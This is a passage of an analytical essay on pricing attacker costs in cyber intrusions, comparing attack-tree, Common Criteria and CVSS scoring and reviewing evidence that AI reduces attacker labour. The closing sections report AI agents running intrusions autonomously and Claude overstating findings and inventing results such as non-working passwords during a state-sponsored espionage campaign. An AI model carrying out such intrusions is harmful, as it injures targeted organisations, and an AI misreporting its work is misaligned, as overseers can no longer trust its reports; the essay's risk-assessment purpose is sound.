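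One way to find out whether an attacker has an exact exchange rate is to change an option slightly. Suppose an attacker can't decide between a fast intrusion with a 38% chance of discovery and one that takes 60 days longer with a 15% chance. If the options were exactly equal in cost, making the fast one $100 cheaper would settle the choice. If the attacker still can't decide, the options were not equal, and no exact price for the extra risk would explain the indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the small improvement argument and reports several objections to it. For example, the attacker might have an exact rate without knowing it, or the idea of "as good as" might be vague.

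An assessor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because all of these cases produce a range of prices, and a range is sometimes enough. If discovery costs the attacker between $20,000 and $100,000, weaponization ranks first throughout, though its share of the total falls from 47% to 39% as the cost of discovery rises.

Chang finds a similarly practical attitude in Aristotle, who denied that money could measure every value but hinted that a stipulated currency might do well enough "for practical purposes". An assessor can also stipulate a price, as long as they disclose that they have done so and show the results at other prices.

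### Whether priced costs add

Labour and cash can reasonably be added within one intrusion, but some other attributes combine differently. Fila and Wideł give rules for attacks where every step is necessary. Costs and times add, probabilities of success multiply, and the skill required is the highest that any step requires. Similarly, an attack needs special equipment if any step does.

Converting costs to money doesn't remove the differences between them. One expert may be enough for two phases that each need one, so an assessor who priced access to an expert at, say, $50,000 and charged it to both phases would count it twice. Setting a higher rate for each day of an expert's work avoids this, but doesn't show whether the attacker could find an expert at all.

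Expected penalties can't always be added either. Buldas and colleagues add them across steps that must all succeed, which is fine if the attacker can be punished separately for each step. If discovery ends the intrusion, the attacker is punished at most once and the sum is too high, just as adding the chances of discovery overstates the overall chance.

Adding up times also gives the wrong total when one piece of work serves two purposes. In Fila and Wideł's imagined theft from a bank account, a single trick gets the thief two things that the online route requires. The usual calculation finds the quickest way to get each thing separately and adds their times. It puts the online route at 145 units of time and a physical theft at 135, so the physical theft looks faster. If the trick counts for both things, the online route takes 125 units and is the faster of the two.

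What an attacker learns about a network during reconnaissance may often be useful after the break-in too. If experts estimate the cost of each phase separately, they may count that learning twice, and the phases will then add up to more than the intrusion costs.

### What a day is worth

Assuming one price for all attackers fails even when the only costs are days and dollars. In the earlier example, the attacker could buy finished weaponization for $50,000 instead of spending $30,000 and 40 days on it. Buying costs $20,000 more and saves 40 days, so each day saved costs $500. An intrusion takes 100 days and $40,000 for an attacker who builds, and 60 days and $60,000 for one who buys.

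Consider three groups that each want to carry out as many of these intrusions as they can in a year. The last two columns show how many more each could carry out, on average, with an extra 180 days or an extra $90,000.

| Group (invented figures) | Days | Cash | Best plan | Gain from 180 days | Gain from $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of cash | 1,000 | $200,000 | Build 5 | 0 | 2.25 |
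| Balanced | 800 | $500,000 | Build 5, buy 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Short of time | 300 | $1,000,000 | Buy 5 | 3 | 0 |

An attacker's binding constraint is the limit it reaches first, so loosening any other limit changes nothing. Cash is the binding constraint for the group at the top of the table, which has 500 spare days it can't use. Time is the binding constraint for the group at the bottom, and the balanced group has run out of both cash and time.

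A limit's shadow price is the gain from loosening it by one unit. For the balanced group, an extra day brings 1/180 of an intrusion and an extra dollar brings 1/90,000. Dividing the first by the second gives an exchange rate of $500 a day, the same as the market's. For the group short of cash, the shadow price of a day is zero, so an extra day is worth nothing to it in dollars. The group short of time would give up any of its spare cash for another day.

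An assessor who valued every attacker's day at $500 would be right only about the balanced group. The $500,000 salary in the Google DeepMind survey has the same limitation, because it sets a single exchange rate between time and money. The attackers most worth studying may be those for whom either time or money has no value.

Shadow prices can also jump as the budget grows. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* calculates the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget, using an imagined factory that an attacker can stop with a cyberattack or by breaking in and destroying a robot. The maximum damage is $200,000 on a budget of 1 or 2, $210,000 on a budget of 3 or 4, and $310,000 on a budget of 5. The fourth unit of budget is therefore worth nothing and the fifth is worth $100,000, so an average price per unit would misstate both.

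### Three attackers and an AI expert

The same thing happens with a single intrusion, which an attacker either can or can't complete. The plain version of the invented intrusion needs 100 days, $40,000, an expert and a willingness to accept a 38% chance of discovery. Each attacker below has 200 days but falls short on one of the other requirements.

| Attacker (invented figures) | Cash | Best skill | Highest acceptable chance of discovery | Binding constraint |
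|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of cash | $25,000 | Expert | 50% | Cash |
| Without an expert | $50,000 | Proficient | 50% | Skill |
| Cautious | $50,000 | Expert | 10% | Detection risk |

If all three attackers get an AI system that supplies expertise, a proficient person can do the weaponization in the same 40 days and for the same cash. This enables only the attacker who lacked an expert. The attacker short of cash already had an expert and still lacks $15,000, and the cautious attacker still faces a 38% chance of discovery.

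A different AI system might do all the weaponization for free. It too would enable the attacker without an expert, and it would also enable the one short of cash, because the intrusion would now need only $10,000. The cautious attacker would still stay away, even though the tool removes half of the intrusion's cost when a day is valued at $1,000.

No tool that helps with only one phase would be enough for the cautious attacker. Reconnaissance and delivery together carry a 10.9% chance of discovery (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), which already exceeds the 10% limit, so even a tool that made the attacker invisible inside the network would not be enough. The attacker could reach 10%, for example, by halving the risk in delivery and cutting the risk inside the network from 30% to about 4%.

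Assessors can easily overlook attackers who lack two of the things they need. An attacker with $25,000 and no expert could not go ahead with only an AI expert or only an extra $15,000, but could with both. An assessor who tested each kind of help separately would find no effect from either.

### The Resource Cost Model

Haga, Meland and Sindre began with the hypothesis that an attacker's resources reduce largely to money, but ended up using limits as well. They call their method in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* the Resource Cost Model. For each of the seven phases, the analyst lists everything the attacker needs, in five classes:

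- Skill covers knowledge of the field, the ability to develop malware, and the use of existing tools or guides.
- Tangible resources are hardware and other physical objects.
- Logic means commercially available software, data sets, and criminal tools or services.
- Logic-atomic resources are ones that can't be divided further, such as an email address or a password.
- Behavioral resources are actions that form part of the attack, such as bribing someone.

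The attacker needs every resource on the list but can choose among ways of getting each one. The model adds up the lowest cost of getting each resource across all the phases to find the attack's minimum cost, and the highest to find its maximum.

Each alternative also has a confidence value between 0 and 1. The model averages these values for each resource and then multiplies the averages together. If each of the seven phases had three resources with a confidence of 0.9, the confidence in the total would be 0.9²¹, or about 11%. Haga, Meland and Sindre think it natural that confidence falls as the list grows, but an analyst who lists resources in more detail also gets a lower confidence from the same knowledge. Errors in separate estimates may partly cancel, and the multiplication doesn't account for this.

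They then tried to use the total cost to predict who might carry out an attack, by matching it to the assumed wealth of different kinds of attacker. This was "not a very useful way" of doing it, because the wealthiest attacker isn't always the most likely one. They built a set of exclusion rules instead. The model rules out a type of attacker if any of the following is true:

- The minimum cost of the attack is more than they can afford.
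- Gathering the resources takes longer than their motivation would last.
- Some resource requires more technical skill than they have.
- Some resource requires breaking the law and they are unwilling to do so.
- Some resource requires inside access and they don't have it.

These rules work as constraints, so slack in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. Their "terrorist" profile, for example, is well funded and highly motivated but has minimal technical skills. The skill rule excludes this attacker from many attacks, though they could carry out almost any if money could buy everything. An attacker with money might be able to hire the missing skill, however, which a strict rule can't allow for.

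Haga, Meland and Sindre illustrate the method with an attack on the electronic chart display that a ship's crew uses for navigation, using costs they made up. Delivery is expensive because the display isn't connected to a network. The total cost varies widely, mostly because the attacker could either buy a display for $10,000 to $30,000 or use cheaper alternatives. After the exclusions, the most probable attacker is the "cyberwarrior", a state-sponsored profile with no limit on cost. Monetary cost did little to narrow the list of possible attackers in this example, since the costs other than delivery and the display were fairly low.

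### Keeping the costs separate

Attack trees can hold several costs without converting them. The simplest method is to treat some costs as limits and minimise another. The article on Schneier on Security gives the example of opening a safe without special equipment, where the cheapest way is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person more, so that a bribe cost $80,000, the cheapest way would be to use threats, at $60,000. The extra pay would add $60,000 to the cost of the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, because the attacker would switch to threats.

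The costs to treat as limits depend on the attacker. Schneier expects organised criminals to be able to afford expensive attacks and to accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually avoid anything illegal. *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata* (Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) similarly treats an attack's success as dependent on time, budget, skill level and risk appetite. Its method can find the shortest time in which an attacker with a given budget could finish.

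An assessor who doesn't know the attacker's limits can still discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the options that no other option dominates. The table shows four ways to carry out the invented intrusion.

| Route (invented figures) | Labour time | Cash outlay | Skill threshold | Chance of discovery |
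|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | 100 days | $40,000 | Expert | 38% |
| Buy the tool | 60 days | $60,000 | Proficient | 38% |
| Build it and work slowly | 160 days | $45,000 | Expert | 15% |
| Buy a worse tool | 70 days | $65,000 | Proficient | 45% |

Buying the worse tool takes more days and cash than buying the better one, needs the same skill and is riskier, so it is the wrong choice at any exchange rate. The other three routes form the Pareto set, and each is best for some attacker.

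The alternatives also change what limits each attacker. The attacker without an expert has $50,000 and could buy the better tool with another $10,000, so money can replace the missing expert. An assessor who considered only building the tool would have concluded that extra money was worthless to this attacker. Working slowly brings the cautious attacker closer to an acceptable risk of detection, but 15% is still too high.

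Fila and Wideł developed an efficient way to calculate Pareto sets for attack trees with several attributes. The method may discard very few options, because the more costs an assessor includes, the more likely it is that each option is best on one of them. The Pareto set also gives no percentages, so an assessor needs another method to divide, say, forty test runs among the phases.

In the invented intrusion, actions inside the network take more labour, elapsed time and cash than either the reconnaissance phase or the delivery and exploitation phase, need the same skill, and carry a higher chance of discovery. They therefore rank above both phases at any exchange rates, provided the rates are the same for each phase. Only weaponization could rank higher. With labour at $1,000 a day, which of the two ranks first depends on whether discovery costs the attacker more than $112,000.

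## Scoring schemes that add unlike costs

An assessor who doesn't want to convert time, skill and access into money can give each of them points and add these up. Evaluators of IT products do this under the Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying such products, and call the total "attack potential". A company that wants a firewall or smartcard certified submits the product to an accredited laboratory. Evaluators there look for flaws, try to exploit them, and score how much an attacker needs for each successful attack. The product fails if any successful attack scores too low.

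### Five factors and a pass mark

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each up to six months (17); 19 for anything longer |
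| Expertise | General technical knowledge | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

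The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in the annex that contains these points but does not change the points themselves.

The expertise score is the highest level that any step of the attack needs, like the skill threshold of an intrusion. Several proficient people working together still score 3. A second expert adds two points, but only if the two experts work in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

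Access is "moderate" if the attacker needs it for less than a month and needs fewer than 100 copies of the product. It is "difficult" if the attack takes at least a month of access or at least 100 copies. This factor comes closest to measuring detection risk, because long access gives the defender more chances to notice, but it leaves out the consequences of discovery for the attacker. If the attacker can't get enough access at all, for example because regular patrols would find them first, evaluators treat the attack as impossible whatever its point total. The scheme has no separate factor for money, though very expensive equipment can count as bespoke.

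The pass mark depends on the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) that the company wants, from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels involve a stricter examination.

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels at which the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | EAL1 to EAL7 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 to EAL7 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL5 to EAL7 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

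### Two attacks that score 12

IPA, a Japanese government agency that promotes information technology, scores an example attack in a guide for evaluators. An expert modifies an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. The expert needs only public information and has unlimited access to the product. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 0 for access and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of 12. A product with this flaw can still pass at EAL1 to EAL3 but fails at EAL4.

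Suppose a layman can break a different product in two weeks to a month, using public information, moderate access and a specialised device. This hypothetical attack also scores 12 (4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4), so the two products get the same verdict at every level.

An AI system that supplied all the missing expertise would let a layman carry out the expert's attack. The score for that attack would fall from 12 to 6, and the product exposed to it would fail at every level. The layman's attack would stay at 12 because it never needed expertise. If the AI also helped the layman finish within two weeks, the score for the layman's attack would fall only to 10, and the verdict would be the same.

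The total of 12 therefore doesn't show how exposed a product is to AI, just as one total cost doesn't show which attackers a tool would enable. An assessor would need the five separate scores.

Several of the five scores can change at once. In another of IPA's examples, a proficient person succeeds in less than a day with a published tool that works without modification, and the attack scores 3. Because the tool is available, the time score is 2 lower than in the expert's attack, expertise is 3 lower and equipment is 4 lower. An AI system that could modify the tool might also lower several scores, so changing only the expertise score probably understates its effect.

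### The exchange rates inside the points

Up to a month of work scores 4 points, the same as moderate access or specialised equipment. Up to two months of work scores the same as sensitive information about the product or a bespoke device. These equivalences are exchange rates too, but they are harder to notice than a salary because nobody has to state them.

The amount of time that expertise is worth depends on how long the attack takes. An attack that takes an expert a month scores 10, the same as one that takes a layman three months, so expertise is worth two extra months and the layman takes three times as long. An attack that takes an expert a week scores 7, the same as one that takes a layman two months, so expertise is worth nearly eight extra weeks and the layman takes more than eight times as long.

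These rates can be plausible. In McQueen and colleagues' time-to-compromise model, an expert needs 2.9 days and a novice 55.5 days to compromise the same component, and both score 7 when only time and expertise are counted. The model is unvalidated, so the match only weakly supports the point values. An intermediate attacker in the same model needs 6.5 days, which scores 4 if "intermediate" means proficient. Evaluators would use that lower score, because a product has to withstand the least demanding attack.

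The Common Criteria Maintenance Board expects attackers to trade the factors against one another, for instance by substituting expertise or equipment for time. Evaluators are supposed to use the less "expensive" combination, so the points determine both which route counts as least "expensive" and how the product scores on it.

Other experts have weighted the costs differently. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) replaces the general points with a table for smartcards and adds a sixth factor for special test samples of the product. It also scores each attack in two parts, identification (creating and demonstrating the attack) and exploitation (repeating it on another copy of the product from a written script).

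| Points | General scheme | Smartcards, identification | Smartcards, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert instead of layman | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Between two weeks and a month | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Expertise counts for more than a few weeks of work when somebody is creating an attack, but for less when somebody is repeating it. This makes sense because the person repeating it has instructions to follow. A single exchange rate between time and skill would therefore be wrong for at least one of these stages. Weights for the phases of an intrusion probably have the same problem, since weaponization mostly involves creating something, while many later phases can follow a script.

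### Adding levels that have only an order

The expertise levels are only ranked, but the scheme treats the steps from layman to proficient and from proficient to expert as equal, at 3 points each. It also treats the step from public to restricted information as equal to either of them.

Any other numbers in the same order would rank the levels just as well, but they could change which attack counts as harder. Suppose moderate access scored 6 instead of 4, still between easy access at 1 and difficult access at 10. The layman's attack would then score 14 and the expert's would stay at 12. The layman's attack would count as Moderate, and its product would pass at EAL4 while the other product still failed. If an expert scored 9 for expertise instead, the expert's attack would be the harder one, at 15.

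The ranking of two attacks by total points stays the same under every such change only when one scores at least as high as the other on all five factors. This is the condition for Pareto dominance, which can be checked without adding the scores.

Time has a true zero and equal units, but the scheme loses some of that when it converts time to points. Seven months and seven years both score 19. Eight days and fourteen days both score 2, while fifteen days scores 4. If the expert in the official example needed one more day, the total would rise from 12 to 14 and the product would pass at EAL4. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board lets evaluators use an in-between value when a factor falls close to a boundary. A score of 3 for fifteen days would give a total of 13, and the product would still fail.

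The factors also overlap, so the same weeks can count twice. An attack that requires five weeks of continuous access takes at least five weeks of elapsed time, so it scores 10 for access and 7 for time.

### Risk matrices and CVSS

Researchers have criticised this kind of arithmetic in other fields. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the coloured grids that organisations use to rate hazards by likelihood and severity. Each cell of the grid, such as "likely" and "moderate", has a rating that applies to every hazard in it. Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

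Suppose a risk matrix has one likelihood category for 20% to 40%, another for 40% to 60%, and a severity category for losses of $20 million to $40 million. A 39% chance of losing $39 million is an expected loss of about $15 million, and a 41% chance of losing $21 million is an expected loss of about $9 million. The matrix may still rate the second risk as worse, because it has the same severity and falls into the higher likelihood category.

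Cox also found that matrices can do worse than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. His results are for scores that multiply two quantities and don't transfer directly to a sum of five. But the five factors are often negatively correlated too across the ways of attacking one product, because attackers replace expertise with time and time with equipment. Few of these attacks dominate one another, so their ranking depends heavily on how many points the scheme assigns to each factor.

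The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3 assigned numbers to labels and multiplied some of them. A flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network got 0.85 for that property, and one that required physical contact got 0.2. The formula therefore treated the network flaw as more than four times as exploitable, other things being equal.

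In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the designers of CVSS had done arithmetic on ordinal labels without justifying the formula. They added that many organisations used the score to measure risk, although it was meant to measure severity.

FIRST published version 4 in 2023 and replaced the formula. The labels in the new version can combine in about 15 million ways, which the designers sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared example flaws from different groups and judged which was more severe, and the designers ranked the groups from these comparisons. They then fitted the ranking to the scale from 0 to 10, with small adjustments for differences within a group.

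This answers much of the objection, because the order now comes from judgments about whole flaws rather than from multiplying labels. But the adjustments within a group still depend on assumed distances between levels, and the scores still look like measurements. A flaw that scores 8 ranks above one that scores 4, but the method doesn't establish that it is twice as severe.

### Why evaluators use the points anyway

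The Common Criteria Maintenance Board says that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for some kinds of product. Evaluators still have good reasons to use them.

One reason is consistency. IPA says the Common Criteria method is meant to give the same result at any accredited laboratory, whereas the methods and quality of commercial security testing vary between providers. It gives no data on how often laboratories agree. The official documents also contain inconsistencies. In the annex's example, a layman with "easy" access and standard equipment guesses a short numeric code in about 42 hours. The annex gives a total of 1, although its table gives 1 point for the time and another for easy access. It also places the score below Basic, although Basic starts at zero.

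For smartcards, the laboratory must justify each value, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This procedure probably accounts for much of the consistency, since the wording of the levels leaves room for judgment.

Another reason is experience. The Joint Interpretation Library based its smartcard points on past evaluations and industry advice, and a group of experts keeps its list of example attacks under review. If evaluators find that products they know to be weak are passing, they can change the points or the pass mark. When an attack has become common knowledge, the certification bodies can agree that it is mature, and the time and expertise that went into inventing it then no longer earn points.

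The strongest reason is that evaluators only need to know which side of a line an attack falls on. An attack that scores 3 would need seven more points for the product to pass at even the lowest level, so moderate errors in its score don't matter. They do matter for attacks near the line, such as the one that scores 12.

Raising all the scores and pass marks together can also change the percentages without changing any verdict. If the designers added one point to every level of every factor, a layman would score 1, an expert would score 7, and every total would rise by 5. If the pass marks also rose by 5, every product would get the same verdict as before. But expertise, which made up 6 of the 12 points in the official example (50%), would now make up 7 of 17 (41%). The percentages depend on where the zero points are, and those are arbitrary, since a layman's day of work isn't free.

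### Scoring the phases of an intrusion

An assessor could still try to weight phases with these points. The table below shows the scores for the invented intrusion. They assume that the attacker needs only public information, that delivery needs easy access, that $30,000 of tools count as specialised equipment, and that the 60 days inside the network count as difficult access.

| Phase (invented figures) | Time | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total | Share |
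|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13% |
| Weaponization | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 33% |
| Delivery and exploitation | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 15% |
| Actions inside the network | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 38% |
| Sum of the phases | 22 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 52 | |
| Whole intrusion, scored once | 15 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 35 | |

The phases add up to 52 points, but the intrusion as a whole scores 35, so the shares are fractions of a total that doesn't describe the intrusion. Most of the difference comes from expertise and time. The sum counts expertise four times, although one expert could do all the work. Points for time rise more slowly as an attack gets longer, so the phases scored separately get more of them than the whole attack does.

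The shares also change if the assessor divides the intrusion differently. If the assessor split the 60 days inside the network into three phases of 20 days, each would score 4 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for moderate access. Together they would score 33 instead of 20, and their share would rise from 38% to 51%. Splitting a phase doesn't change its total share of the working days or the cash.

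Smartcard evaluators avoid this problem by scoring the entire attack path, even when it has several steps. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board also warns that flaws that each seem hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, because one can help an attacker exploit another.

Consistency is the reason for using points that applies best to intrusions. A published table would make assessors' judgments easier to compare, and would let two assessors see whether they disagreed about the time, the expertise or the access. But they would have no certification body to settle their disagreement, and even if they agreed on a score, its exchange rates could still be wrong.

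Experience from smartcard testing has so far carried over badly, because smartcard laboratories repeatedly test similar products, whereas the Google DeepMind survey covered thirteen very different attacks. AI may also change the exchange rates between costs faster than anyone can recalibrate them, since making expertise easier to obtain changes how much time or money an expert is worth.

The pass mark doesn't apply to weights, because weights are shares. It could help answer a different question, such as whether an AI system brings a whole intrusion within reach of a particular kind of attacker. Even then, a low score on one factor could offset a high score on another, which is wrong when one factor is a binding constraint on the attacker.

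The method behind CVSS version 4 might be more useful for weighting phases than its scores. Experts could compare phases two at a time and judge which would stop a specified attacker more often, which takes 21 comparisons for the seven phases of the kill chain. This would rank the phases without inventing numerical gaps between them, but an assessor dividing forty test runs would still have to decide how many more to give the top phase than the next.

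## Which of the costs AI has reduced

AI has clearly saved attackers labour time. It has probably let some people with little skill carry out simple intrusions. Whether it saves attackers money depends on what they pay for computing. The evidence on detection risk is thin and mixed.

The evidence comes from controlled tests and from real intrusions. In a test, researchers know how hard the task is, but usually nobody is trying to catch the attacker. In a real intrusion, defenders are often trying to catch the attacker, but nobody knows how that attacker would have done without AI. Most accounts of real intrusions come from companies that sell AI systems, security products or both, and some of these companies gain customers when AI attacks look frightening.

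### Time horizons for cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. From the results it estimates a cyber time horizon, which is much like METR's but requires the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. AISI estimates a horizon of 16 minutes of expert work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

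The 4.7-month doubling time replaced AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one.

The test is too easy for the strongest models in AISI's results from May 2026. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

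The human times in the comparison are less reliable. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. The trend looks more robust than any single time horizon, because the doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

These horizons are in hours of labour, but they don't measure how much labour an attacker saves. Suppose a person needs an hour to set up a task for the model and check the answer. The model then saves seven hours on an eight-hour task but wastes 44 minutes on a 16-minute one. The early horizons were therefore compatible with no saving, while the recent ones are hard to reconcile with that. The tasks still cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

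AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. So the model has some of the skill that only a few people used to have. It is unclear whether a novice could use that skill, because AISI's own staff set up the tests.

### A whole attack on an undefended network

AISI also built two simulated networks, which it calls ranges, to test whether models can carry out many steps in sequence. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack mentioned earlier. It ends with the attacker in control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

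In the May 2026 results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. These results show that a model can do about 20 hours of skilled work without help. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% could easily produce six successes.

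The range tests only part of an intrusion. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in or wait for somebody to open a message. In the invented intrusion, half of the 50 days of waiting fall in delivery and exploitation. The result therefore provides evidence about labour time but little about elapsed time.

AISI's evidence shows even less about detection risk. AISI describes the networks as undefended, so a failed attempt uses only tokens. With a 60% success rate and three independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. In a defended network, the first failure might alert someone, and there might not be a second try. AISI plans to add active defences, and says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to real-world defended systems.

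### AI agents against professional testers

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares ten professionals with several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine real vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals.

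Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, about 70% less than a professional, who costs about $60 an hour. This is a more direct measurement of monetary cost than AISI's, because people and agents worked on the same target and the researchers knew what both cost.

But the agents made more false reports than people did. About 82% of ARTEMIS's reports were valid, so its nine real findings came with roughly two false ones. If a professional spent half an hour on each of the eleven reports to identify the false ones, that would add $330 and shrink the saving from $420 to $90. An attacker might skip this review and check each weakness by trying it, but defenders may notice a failed attempt.

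The researchers list several limits. Participants had up to 10 hours of active work, while most penetration tests run for one or two weeks, so the comparison may favour whoever starts fastest. There were too few participants for a meaningful statistical test. The university's IT staff also knew about the penetration test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The test produced alerts, which AISI's ranges could not, but the alerts didn't stop anybody. If the staff had blocked what they normally block, the test would have measured some of the detection risk.

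Neither AISI's tests nor the ARTEMIS comparison measured how much AI helps a novice, so they don't show whether it has changed the skill an intrusion requires. AISI's models worked alone, and the people in the ARTEMIS study were professionals.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of AI use in a real intrusion. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese and state-sponsored, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

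The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own. Anthropic thought people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

If the 80% to 90% is a share of labour, the group needed 10% to 20% of the usual work for each target, so the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. The top of that range matches the tenfold reduction considered in Google DeepMind's older framework, though only for labour.

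But the share might count actions instead, and then the saving could be much smaller. Suppose a job takes a person 200 commands by hand. With AI, the person issues 100 and the agents issue 900, because agents try many things that a person wouldn't bother with. The agents' share is 90%, but the person's work has only halved. Anthropic's figure measures how much the AI did. The labour saved has to be inferred from that, and nobody outside the group knows how long the campaign would have taken without Claude.

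Cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the claim, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic could see what Claude did better than anybody else, but it also sells Claude, so a story about the model's capabilities is also advertising. However, it also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them. This is the same problem as the false reports from ARTEMIS, and it limits how much labour anyone saves.

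The case tells little about skill. The operators worked for a state and were presumably competent already, so Claude gave them throughput uplift.

### Hours instead of days

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Google's researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), said that this time covered planning, building and carrying out the campaign.

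The six hours are elapsed time, and they exclude the time the attacker took to get in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems before the six hours began. There is also no figure for how long the campaign would have taken by hand, although a few days sounds reasonable for planning and building the tools alone.

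The two articles also differ on who ran the campaign. SecurityWeek attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had already attacked open-source software several times, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker and discusses TeamPCP separately. If TeamPCP was responsible, the AI sped up people who could already do this kind of work, whereas it might also have given an unknown attacker an ability they lacked.

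In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack used against real targets. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that this had changed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts discovered a server where a group of AI agents found flaws in popular web software and exploited them with no person involved. Human labour per attack had fallen close to zero for that part of the intrusion, though somebody had to build the system first.

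Google also has a commercial interest, since *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), its announcement of the November findings, promotes a product that defends against such attacks.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, measures a different interval called breakout time, which runs from an attacker's first access to the moment they move on to another machine. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, according to Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026), which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike credits AI with part of the change, but the average covers all the criminal intrusions it tracked, whether or not the attackers used AI. To attribute the 19-minute drop to AI, CrowdStrike would have to publish separate averages for intrusions with and without it. Better stolen passwords or more experienced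 criminals could also have shortened the time.

CrowdStrike makes stronger claims about agents. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers, said in September 2026 that agents were running full intrusions in minutes and that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 such attackers in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*).

Other cases are slower. The security company Kaspersky investigated attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders used an AI tool. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, a Spanish news article, the intruders took two minutes to establish themselves and then three to four days to take over the network. Two minutes is about 0.05% of three days, so making the first step instantaneous would barely shorten the intrusion. An assessor who judged the speed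 of AI intrusions by that step would be off by a factor of about two thousand. The intruders may have taken days because they were waiting, because they were being cautious or because the AI did some of the work badly, but the figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

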